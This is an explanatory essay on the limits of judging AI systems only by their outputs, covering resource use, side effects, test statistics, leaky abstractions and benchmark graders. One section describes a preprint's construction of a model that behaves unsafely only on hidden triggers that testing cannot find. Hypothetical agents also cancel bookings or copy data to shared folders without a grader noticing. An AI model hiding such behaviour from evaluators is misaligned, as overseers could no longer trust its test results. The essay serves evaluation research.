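# Judging AI systems by their outputs: what black-box evaluation misses about resource use, side effects and coupling

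## What it means to judge a system by its inputs and outputs

A black-box evaluation of an AI system supplies inputs, checks the outputs and ignores how the system got from one to the other. Typical benchmarks are black-box evaluations. The system gets a fixed set of questions or tasks, a program or a person marks its answers, and the score is the share it got right. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, to inform decisions about their use. The definition excludes research into the inner workings of models.

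Judging a system by its inputs and outputs is a much older practice than AI. Engineers call any system a black box when they describe it only by what goes in and what comes out. The inside may be secret, too complicated to follow, or open to inspection but irrelevant. In a 1956 textbook, W. Ross Ashby, an English pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), imagined an experimenter with a sealed device from an alien source. The experimenter flips switches and records what happens, such as a change in the pitch of a sound, a rise in temperature or the movement of a dial. With enough observations, the experimenter can predict quite well what the device will do, but can't tell which mechanism is inside, because many mechanisms would produce the same record.

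Many mechanisms can fit the same record of inputs and outputs. That may frustrate someone studying the brain, but software engineers have mostly used it to their advantage. A programmer can swap one mechanism for another without the program's users having to change anything.

### Hiding the inside on purpose

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules, the pieces that separate programmers write. The program reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The conventional division followed the program's steps of reading, shifting, alphabetizing and printing. Each module worked on tables that an earlier module had left in memory, so the programmers all had to know the layout of those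 tables. In the second division, each module hid one design decision from the others. For example, a line-storage module provided a function that returned the character at a requested line, word and position, so other modules could use the character without depending on where it was stored in memory.

Parnas then considered changes that someone might later want. Changing how characters were packed into memory would mean editing every module of the first design but only one module of the second. He called the criterion behind the second design information hiding. Other parts of the system see only a component's interface, which consists of the declared inputs, outputs and guarantees through which they use it. His alphabetizing module could sort the whole list at the start, search for each item on request, or spread the work over time, and he designed it so that a user "could not detect" when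 the sorting took place. In another module, the interface fixed the order of the circular shifts, which Parnas considered his own design error because it needlessly ruled out some ways of building the module.

The less an interface specifies, the more the implementations behind it can differ in what it leaves out, which usually includes speed. Parnas's two designs would print the same index, but he warned that the second would in most cases run less efficiently if programmers implemented each function in the usual way, because control would keep jumping between modules.

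The same idea applies to a single procedure. *Procedures Functions as Black-Box Abstractions*, from the SICP Comparison Edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, gives two procedures for squaring a number. One multiplies the number by itself. The other takes its logarithm, doubles that and exponentiates the result. "Considering only the values they return", the two should be indistinguishable, and a programmer who needs a square can use a colleague's version of either without reading it. This strictly holds only for positive numbers, because the logarithm of −3 is not a real number and the JavaScript version fails on it. A footnote adds that multiplying may be slower on a machine with large and fast tables of logarithms. The time needed to compute a square therefore depends on the procedure and the hardware, neither of which can be determined from the returned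 value.

### Three programs that sort a million items

Sorting makes the gap easy to measure. Suppose two programs sort a million items and return identical lists. The first uses merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the two. Splitting a million items down to single items takes about 20 rounds of halving, and each round of merging takes at most a million comparisons, so the total is about 20 million. The second uses insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and moves each one back past any larger items before it. In a random list, an item moves past half of the items before it on average. *Runtimes and other results for various comparison-based sorting algorithms* (Perlis, 2002) gives the average counts as n log₂ n for merge sort and n²/4 for insertion sort, which is 250 billion for a million items.

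Those formulas leave out the work of moving data, but they match measurements well. Princeton University's *Analysis of Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, records 9.9997 billion comparisons for insertion sort on 200,000 random numbers, where n²/4 predicts 10 billion. In the slides' timings, taken with a wristwatch on an Apple G5, insertion sort took 23 seconds for 80,000 numbers, which scales to about an hour for a million. Merge sort sorted 4 million in a little over three seconds.

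Now add a third program. It uses merge sort, returns the same list, and also copies the data to a shared folder.

| Program | Returned list | Comparisons | Surroundings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | Correct | About 20 million | Unchanged |
| Insertion sort | Correct | About 250 billion | Unchanged |
| Merge sort with copying | Correct | About 20 million | A copy of the data in a shared folder |

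To check the output, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a rule, program or person that determines whether an output is correct. The oracle for sorting only has to check that no item comes before a smaller one and that the output contains exactly the items that went in. All three programs would pass on any list.

A tester who did measure the amount of computation could still misjudge the programs by choosing the wrong lists. If the million items are already in order, insertion sort needs only about a million comparisons, while the version of merge sort in Perlis's table still makes its 20 million. On such lists, insertion sort looks like the more efficient program, though it is usually less efficient. The amount of computation depends on the particular run and input, so a program's name or past record is only a rough guide to it.

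### What a run leaves behind

A little notation helps to keep these things apart. A run starts from an input *x*, an internal state *s* and a state of the surroundings *w*, and it has four results:

(*x*, *s*, *w*) → (*y*, *s*′, *r*, *w*′)

Here *y* is the output, *s*′ the new internal state, *r* the resources used and *w*′ the surroundings after the run. Stanford University's *A Problem With I/O* treats a command that prints a line of text in roughly this way, as a function that takes a string and a world and returns a new world in which the string is on the screen.

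The verdict of an output-only evaluation depends only on the system's final answer or product. In the notation, the oracle uses *x* and *y* and ignores *s*′, *r* and *w*′, so two systems that return the same *y* for the same *x* get the same verdict, however much they differ in the other three.

The internal state is whatever the system carries into its next run, such as a stored copy of an earlier result or a chatbot's notes about its user. Resource use is the time, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), money, memory, hardware or energy a system consumes to produce an output. A side effect is any change a system makes to its surroundings beyond the requested output or outcome, such as the copy in the shared folder.

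Programmers often use "side effect" more narrowly, which led to a disagreement over *Functional Side Effects*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay describes two programs that each simulate a person for an hour and then return 0. One tortures the simulated person and the other tries to give that person what they value. It argues that anyone who would rather run the second program cares about something other than the output. A commenter objected that in programming a side effect is a change to the calling program's state by some route other than the returned value, and the author conceded that the term was a poor choice. Another commenter held that the simulation is itself an output.

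The example also shows a limit of the four-part picture, which compares the start of a run with its end. Both programs might finish with the same output, resource use and surroundings, but differ in what they did along the way. A more ordinary example is a program that opens a private folder to the public for ten minutes and then closes it again, which leaves no trace in *w*′. To catch that, an evaluator needs a log, a step-by-step record of what the system received, did and produced.

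The three discarded results also depend on one another. Coupling is a dependence through which a system and its surroundings affect each other, whether or not it appears in the interface. An insertion sort that occupies a shared server for an hour slows every other program there, and their demands slow the sort in turn. The description "takes a list, returns it in order" omits this interaction. Software engineers call an abstraction leaky when details it is meant to hide still affect the user.

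### What counts as the output

A classifier assigns inputs to categories, and its output is a label, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. People rarely disagree about what that output includes.

A chatbot's output is text, but it isn't always clear which text counts. Many current models generate reasoning tokens, text that comes before the answer and that the provider often charges for without showing it to the user. An evaluator can treat that text as part of the output, part of the cost, or part of the system's inner workings. In a long conversation, it is also unclear whether to evaluate the last reply or the whole exchange.

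The difficulty is greatest with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a sequence of actions with tools, such as running code or sending email. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Checking the database is better than trusting the message, but it changes what "output" means, because the evaluator now treats one part of *w*′ as *y* and leaves the rest unexamined. If the agent also cancelled the traveller's hotel, a grader that checks only for the flight reservation will still pass it.

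Evaluators must also decide what counts as part of the black box. A language model becomes an agent only inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Adding an email tool to the harness, for example, allows the same model to have side effects that it could not have before.

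The line between output and side effect depends on what the person describing the system wants from it. *Input and Output*, an introductory text from Creative Python Computing, illustrates this with a recipe for instant noodles. Following the recipe produces a hot bowl of noodles and probably a dirty pot. The stated output omits the pot because it lists only the purpose of following the recipe, which comes from the problem someone wants to solve. A person hired to wash up would write a different list. Similarly, Ashby's experimenter treated a rise in temperature as one of the device's responses, while most computer users regard heat as waste.

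The person who writes the specification (the statement of what the system should do) therefore chooses where to draw the line, often without noticing. A poor choice can also count against the agent. In one airline task from a test of customer-service agents, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test as written marked this as a failure, although in Anthropic's view the user ended up with a better solution.

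### A different complaint about black boxes

In public debate, by contrast, calling a neural network a "black box" is usually a complaint that people can't understand why it gave a certain answer, even when they have every number inside it. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) likens chatbots to magic because the user speaks a wish and the machine grants it without explaining how.

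An engineer who treats a sorting routine as a black box, by contrast, could read the code but chooses not to. The two problems also need different remedies. A full explanation of how a network chose its answer would not show what the electricity cost, whereas an observer can time the network, meter its tokens or list the files it changed without understanding how it works. Most of *r* and *w*′ lies outside the box and can be observed without opening it. Output-only evaluation is therefore considerably narrower than evaluation without access to the inside, although people tend to conflate the two. The survey by Burden and colleagues covers only behaviour, yet it lists cost, whether monetary, environmental or ethical, among the things an evaluation can measure.

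### When the rest can be ignored

There is a good argument for caring about outputs first. *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, another LessWrong essay, asks what people mean when they say that a phone finds the shortest route to the pub. The phone only lights up pixels, and meanwhile it turns energy from its battery into the motion of nearby air. The essay answers that the phone "finds the route" because someone who wants the route can get it by using the phone "with very little overhead". This seems right as an account of how people talk about machines, but overhead is a matter of resources. One version of the essay's criterion counts abstract resources such as time and memory, and another counts physical ones, including energy, hardware and money. Its author prefers the physical version because those are the resources people care about saving. Even a definition built around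 usefulness therefore has to put some limit on *r*.

How tight that limit should be depends on the setting. If the three sorting programs run on a list of a thousand items, on an isolated machine that its owner will wipe afterwards, merge sort needs about 10,000 comparisons and insertion sort about 250,000, but both finish too quickly for a user to notice the difference. The third program has no shared folder to write to. An output check is therefore enough to accept any of the three. On a busy hospital server with a million patient records, all three would still pass the output check, but insertion sort would tie up the machine for an hour, and the third program would expose the records to everyone with access to the shared folder.

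The check discards the same things in both settings. Differences in *s*′, *r* and *w*′ would change people's choice of program on the server but not on the isolated machine. AI systems now work in both kinds of setting, which raises the same question of when discarding everything but the output does no harm.

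## What black-box testing can and cannot establish

Even when only the output matters, a tester sees just a small share of the outputs a system will produce. Software testers have always worked under this constraint and have standard ways of choosing which outputs to examine.

### How testers choose their cases

Suppose a shop installs a chatbot that decides whether to accept returns. Under its specification, customers can return full-price items up to 30 days after delivery and can't return sale items. A black-box tester works from this specification and never looks at the code, the prompt or the model.

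The tester first divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the specification treats alike. Here they would be full-price items within 30 days, full-price items after 30 days, sale items, and invalid requests such as a delivery date in the future. One or two cases from each class represent the rest. The tester then adds boundary values, in this case day 30 and day 31. Programmers sometimes write "less than" where they mean "less than or equal to", which would produce a wrong ruling only on day 30. ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, part of a syllabus for certifying software testers, teaches both techniques as black-box methods. An international standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE calls them "specification-based", a more exact name because the cases come from the specification.

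Testers can also try combinations of conditions, such as a sale item that arrived late, or draw inputs at random. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Advanced Level Syllabus* (2025) covers both. When testers choose cases by hand, they concentrate on where mistakes seem likely, so the share of cases that fail is a poor guide to how often customers will get a wrong ruling. To estimate that, the tester needs a random sample of real customer messages.

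Finally, the tester applies the oracle to each output. If the chatbot replies only "yes" or "no", a short program can check the answer by comparing the dates. If it replies in sentences, a person or another model has to read them.

Testing with equivalence classes assumes that the system handles every member of a class in the same way. This is plausible for a program that compares a date with a number. But a language model responds to the exact wording of a message, so it might rule correctly on a request in plain English and wrongly on the same request with a spelling mistake or in Portuguese. The specification mentions neither spelling nor language, so a tester who followed it exactly would put all of these requests in one class.

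### The case for judging by outputs

The shop doesn't need the chatbot maker's permission to run such tests. Even if it can reach the model only over the internet, it can send requests and compare the replies with its own policy. It can also send the same 200 requests to the chatbot, a fifty-line program and a shop assistant, and see which gets the most rulings right, even though the three have nothing in common internally. The shop is paying for correct rulings, and someone who inspected the chatbot's internals would still have to predict its rulings from what they found.

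The forum essay *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* judges what an algorithm does by whether someone can use it to get the result "with very little overhead". The formal version of this test uses reduction, an idea from computer science. One task reduces to another if, given any machine that solves the second, someone can build a machine that solves the first by interacting with it, without using many more resources than the original machine. If two tasks reduce to each other, the essay argues, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really doing". By this standard, if the shop could get correct rulings from the chatbot's word predictions with very little overhead, no one could object that the chatbot is merely predicting words and not applying the returns policy. A list of correct rulings can't establish whether the overhead is that low.

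Commenters on the essay raised a different difficulty, which is that success in tested cases may not carry over to others. One pointed out that people once expected a chess-playing machine to need general strategic thinking that would be useful elsewhere. Programmers then built machines that played very well using methods specific to chess, so success at chess implied much less about other tasks than people had assumed. Another commenter used the example of Godot, a program for making video games, which uses shortcuts to reproduce how light usually looks. The equations of light are a better guide to how a room full of odd reflective materials would look. The difference hardly matters in ordinary scenes, but it matters in scenes that nobody has checked, and a tester who sees only a system's outputs has the same problem with untested cases.

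A chatbot that passes its tests can still fail on requests nobody tried, give answers that are bad in ways the tests didn't check, or do something that doesn't show up in its answers. Testers need a different remedy for each of these problems.

### Inputs that nobody tried

Suppose the system fails on a share *e* of the inputs that users send. A test drawn at random from those inputs passes with probability 1 − *e*, and *m* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *e*)^*m*. If *e* is 1 in 10,000 and the tester runs 300 tests, that probability is 0.9999^300, or about 97%, so the tester will very likely see no failures.

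To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs (1 − *e*)^*m* to be at most 0.05. This takes about 3/*e* tests, or 30,000 here. If failures are ten times rarer, the tester needs ten times as many tests for the same chance of seeing one.

| Random tests, all drawn from real use | Chance of missing a failure rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
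| 3,000 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 5% |

A clean run of 300 tests is decent evidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 inputs, because a system that failed on 1 in 100 would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Whether this is good enough depends on the stakes and the scale of use. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a shop that handles 50 returns a day would make one wrong ruling about every 200 days, while a service that handles a million requests a day would make about 100 a day.

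Software that can kill people when it fails, such as flight control, must meet the most demanding reliability standards. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers whether testing could establish reliability that high. Its example is a system allowed no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

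Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

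Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can confirm by testing that the failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times as frequent as they would be if independent, yet a tester could run the system for a century and most likely never see one. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that the paper discusses, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

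These figures depend heavily on how often the system receives an input. Flight-control software receives ten or more a second. By the same calculation, a system that received one input a day could go through its tests in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. AI systems that make occasional decisions may therefore be quicker to test, though Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". A modest level may be enough for a shop's returns chatbot.

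Establishing with certainty that a system will never fail is harder than estimating how often it fails, because its response can depend on its internal state as well as on the latest input. Edward F. Moore, an American mathematician, proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no finite experiment can distinguish an unknown machine from all possible alternatives. Whatever inputs the experimenter tries, some other machine would give the same responses and behave differently later. For example, it could copy the original while counting its inputs, then change its behaviour one step after the experiment ends.

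Moore's result changes if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of internal states and knows that the machine can always get from any state to any other. A finite experiment can then identify the machine, but it may take too long to carry out. A combination lock has few states, yet someone who doesn't know a ten-digit combination may have to try billions of sequences to open it. Testing every possible input to a language model is also impractical, even if message length is limited, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 messages of just 20 tokens.

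A more practical weakness of the sampling formula is that it assumes the tests resemble real use. In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out what can happen when they don't. In one example, a developer tests a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and a buyer then uses it in a region where it snows on nearly every trip.

In the preprint's model, inputs called triggers bring out unsafe behaviour. They make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in use. *L* is the difference in average loss (a score for how bad the outcome is, from 0 to 1) between triggers and other inputs. The evaluator runs *m* random tests, then estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on triggers.

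With probability (1 − ε)^*m*, the tests include no trigger, and the evaluator has the same record for both models. Their true losses differ by δ*L*. Any single estimate lies at least half that distance from one of the two true values, and the evaluator has an even chance of facing the model for which the estimate is that far off. Half of a half is a quarter, so in the worst case the evaluator's expected error is at least

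(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

If triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 10 inputs in use, and *L* is 1, the unsafe model's loss in use is 10 percentage points higher than the safe model's. After 300 tests, the expected error is at least 2.4 points. After 30,000, the lower bound falls to about 0.12 points, because the tests have probably included a trigger by then.

An evaluator can also choose each test based on earlier answers, as people do when they try to provoke a failure. To rule out any advantage from this, Srivastava scatters the triggers so that every query, however clever, hits one with probability ε. The bound then becomes (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is a thousand times smaller in the example above, because scattering makes triggers just as rare in use, on average, as in testing. To get a large gap against an evaluator who chooses tests freely, Srivastava uses cryptography. Whoever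 supplies the inputs in use holds a secret key for making triggers, and an evaluator without the key can't find a trigger in any feasible time.

The preprint's extension to triggers that change the output only partly contains a slip, because the formula gives zero in the case where it should match the main result for evaluators who choose their tests. The bound for random testing uses a standard argument and doesn't depend on that extension. But it assumes that the unsafe model behaves perfectly on everything except triggers, and Srivastava states that these are worst-case constructions, which don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. A car that drives badly in heavy snow probably drives somewhat worse in light snow too, and a tester who noticed that could investigate. The results rule out a black-box guarantee that covers every conceivable model, but they don't show how often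 real models have failures this well hidden.

### Properties the oracle does not check

If the oracle detects only a share *c* of failures, rather than all of them as assumed so far, the chance that *m* tests all appear to pass is (1 − *ce*)^*m*. If it detects half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many tests. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, *c* is zero for that kind, and no number of tests will reveal it.

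METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has estimated how much one widely used oracle overlooks. The oracle is the automated grader for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues, mostly fault reports, from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the grader runs a set of tests on it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The grader had passed 265 of the patches, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them.

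Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Overall, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the grader.

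The reviewers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported problem. In those cases, the tests missed functional faults, which people rely on them to find.

METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after review, so the rejections don't show that the agents couldn't do better. The maintainers also judged old issues without their usual automated checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may be smaller for later models. METR also found some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but this was weaker when it looked only at models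 that had been the best of their time.

Running the same grader on thousands more issues would have given a more precise estimate of how often patches pass the tests, but it would not have closed the gap between that rate and how often maintainers would accept them. To measure acceptance, an evaluator has to improve the oracle, for instance by adding tests for the rest of the project, a style checker or a human reviewer. These are still black-box methods because they work from the patch itself. They cost more, though, and METR had to pay its reviewers by the hour.

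An oracle can also be too strict. The tests in such benchmarks often come from a human developer's original change, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written to validate one specific change can reject other sound solutions. METR found little of this in its own sample. Its maintainers reviewed patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected valid work. Even so, a tester who makes an oracle stricter should check whether it now rejects valid solutions as well as faulty ones.

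### Effects that no output contains

Suppose the tester now has enough time to try every possible input, and an oracle that detects every fault in every answer. The shop is choosing between two chatbots, and for any request, both give the same reply. When a customer asks whether she can return her kettle, both correctly tell her that she can. Chatbot A looks up her order and answers. Chatbot B reads every order in the database, generates fifty times as many reasoning tokens, and leaves a copy of the conversation in a folder that all the staff can open.

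The two chatbots get the same verdict because, as with the three sorting programs, it depends only on the input *x* and the output *y*. Running more tests adds values of *x*, and improving the oracle applies a better rule to the same *x* and *y*. Neither takes into account the resources used, *r*, or the surroundings afterwards, *w*′, which is where A and B differ.

Some effects eventually show up in the output. If chatbot B's copies filled the disk, a later request might fail, and a tester running a long enough series of tests would see the failure. Butler and Finelli allow for a similar delay inside the program, where a fault can corrupt the internal state and produce a wrong answer only later. A tester who restarts the system before every test would miss both. But many effects never reach an output, and the copied conversation could sit in its folder for years without changing any ruling.

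The tester could expose the difference between A and B by checking that folder after each run, but that would be a new measurement, and it would cover only that folder. A tester who didn't suspect the folder would have no reason to look there, so a log of everything the system touched can be more useful than another specific check.

Whether a reviewer can see a side effect may depend on where it occurs. In METR's study, some agents left debugging files in their patches. METR deleted these by hand before the review because nobody had told the agents to clean up. It could do so only because the files were part of the patch. If an agent had left the same files elsewhere on the machine, a reviewer reading the patch would not have seen them.

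## Why tested components can fail as a system

Engineers usually test the parts of a large system separately before combining them. This only helps if good results for the parts carry over to the whole.

The standard argument that tested components will work together is that each one is guaranteed to behave in a specified way if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Those surroundings include the other components, so one component's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption. If every assumption holds and the components affect one another only through their interfaces, the whole system works as intended and nobody needs to look inside any component.

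Suppose the shop with the returns chatbot keeps its delivery dates in a separate order database, and both components have passed their own tests. The database is guaranteed to give the correct date for every order, and the chatbot is guaranteed to rule correctly if dates arrive with the month first. But the database writes the day first. A customer whose kettle arrived on 3 April asks on 20 April whether she can return it. The chatbot receives 03/04, reads it as 4 March, counts 47 days instead of 17 and refuses the return.

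Promises can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose a payment program sends a refund only after the warehouse program confirms the return, while the warehouse program confirms the return only after the refund has gone out. Each program works in a test where the tester supplies the other's message, but when the two run together, they wait forever. To prevent this, an engineer has to order the promises so that each relies only on steps that other components have already completed.

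### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996) traced the accident to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on earlier Ariane rockets this allowed a quick restart if someone halted the countdown at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the rocket would use the same software as its predecessor.

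The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Engineers had reasoned that the value would stay within range, but Ariane 5 built up much more horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4 did, and the conversion failed. The unit's processor then shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they could go.

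The conversion was safe only for flights like Ariane 4's, and the main computer could steer correctly only if it received real flight data. The backup unit protected against faults that were unlikely to strike both units at once, such as a broken part, but not against this software error, because both units ran identical software and responded to the same motion. The supplier had followed its specification in making the processor stop, as the Inquiry Board noted, so the behaviour that destroyed the rocket would have passed a test against that specification.

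The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Feeding it simulated signals on the ground would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed it, but the engineers ran them with software in place of the two inertial units. The Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

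Limited processor time also contributed to the failure. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail, but they protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. Checking the unit's outputs would not have revealed this workload limit.

A component test with the right trajectory would have caught the fault, so flight 501 is a better argument for documenting the assumptions behind a component than against testing components. The unit's specification didn't mention the limits that followed from its implementation, and the Board thought that declaring these limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

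### Effects outside the interface

The values that caused the failure of flight 501 came from the motion the unit was meant to measure, but components can also affect one another in ways their interfaces don't describe.

Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) uses the example of TCP, a protocol that resends lost packets so that programs can treat an unreliable network as reliable. On an overloaded network, TCP still delivers the data, but very slowly. If a payment program gives up after five seconds, the payment fails, even though TCP would eventually have delivered every byte correctly. Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." *Forget about Leaky Abstractions*, a critique of the law, recounts another of his examples, in which database queries that look equivalent take different amounts of time.

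*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that the law of leaky abstractions is "overly dogmatic". Software for multiplying very large integers, for instance, returns the same product no matter how the processor multiplies small ones, although the processor still affects how long the calculation takes. Whether an abstraction leaks therefore depends on what its users need from it, and the law is most convincing when they care about time or other resources.

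Users can also make a hidden detail important by relying on it. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its maker promises in the contract. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* discusses this observation for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. Suppose the shop's payment program issues a refund whenever the chatbot's reply begins with "Yes", but the chatbot's specification requires only a correct ruling in plain English. When a new version starts its replies with "Certainly", the refunds stop, though a grader would still mark every reply correct. Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb about widely used systems, and if a component has only two users, its maker can ask them what they rely on.

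Gregor Kiczales, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that callers should have some say over what happens behind an interface. In *Beyond the black box* (1996), he observed that many programmers already broke the black-box rule to make their programs fast enough. Lecture notes from the University of Washington, *Open implementation or, "clients know best"*, describe a 100-by-100 spreadsheet that a programmer builds by opening a window for each cell. The program is correct, but it may be too slow to use if the window software's author expected about ten windows.

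*Open Implementation Design Guidelines*, by Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, works through a smaller example, a module that stores a set of items and can add, delete or look up an item. The best way to store the set depends on its size and on how often the program performs each operation, and one software library offered eleven versions. In the paper's design, the caller can describe the expected use when creating a set, for example 10,000 items with many lookups but few additions. The module then chooses a suitable method, and the caller never sees how that method works.

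The caller can also omit the description and accept a general-purpose default. Kiczales and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong description may lead to something slower than the default, and that even a correct one doesn't guarantee the best method. They still hide most of the component's internals, but they no longer assume that an interface need only cover the values a component returns.

### Components that learn from data

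Learned components cause further trouble because nobody writes down exactly what their behaviour depends on. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes problems that Google engineers had in maintaining such systems. The paper is based on experience and doesn't measure how common each problem is, but its examples are easy to reproduce on a small scale.

The paper sums up entanglement as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose the shop trains a model to detect returned boxes with the kettle missing. A full box weighs 1.5 kg, but the warehouse scale reads 0.2 kg too high, so the model learns that a full box reads 1.7 kg and flags anything below 1.6 kg. After a technician repairs the scale, it passes its own test, but the model flags every full box. Retraining would fix this, but it might also change how much the model relies on other inputs,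 such as the customer's history, and so change decisions that had nothing to do with the scale.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. Suppose the shop's fraud model writes a score from 0 to 1 into a log, and the marketing team sends vouchers to customers who score below 0.5. If the fraud team switches to a scale from 0 to 100, almost everyone stops receiving vouchers. The fraud team has no reason to test for this, because it doesn't know that marketing uses the score. Hyrum's law applies here too, because anyone who can read the log can come to depend on it.

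Hidden feedback loops arise when two systems influence each other through the world outside them, which can include people's behaviour. Sculley and colleagues mention trading models at two separate investment firms, where an improvement or a bug in one could change how the other buys and sells. In a simpler case, two shops use automatic pricing, with one setting its price 2% below its rival's and the other 5% above. After each has responded once, prices have risen by 2.9%, because 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029, and at that rate they double in about 24 rounds. Both programs follow their rules correctly, and a tester who gave either one a fixed rival price would find nothing wrong.

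### One model, two scores

Current language models are also sensitive to the software around them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

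| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Approximate cost, Standard → Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 → $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 → $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 → $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 → $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 → $21,000 |
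| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 → $23,000 |

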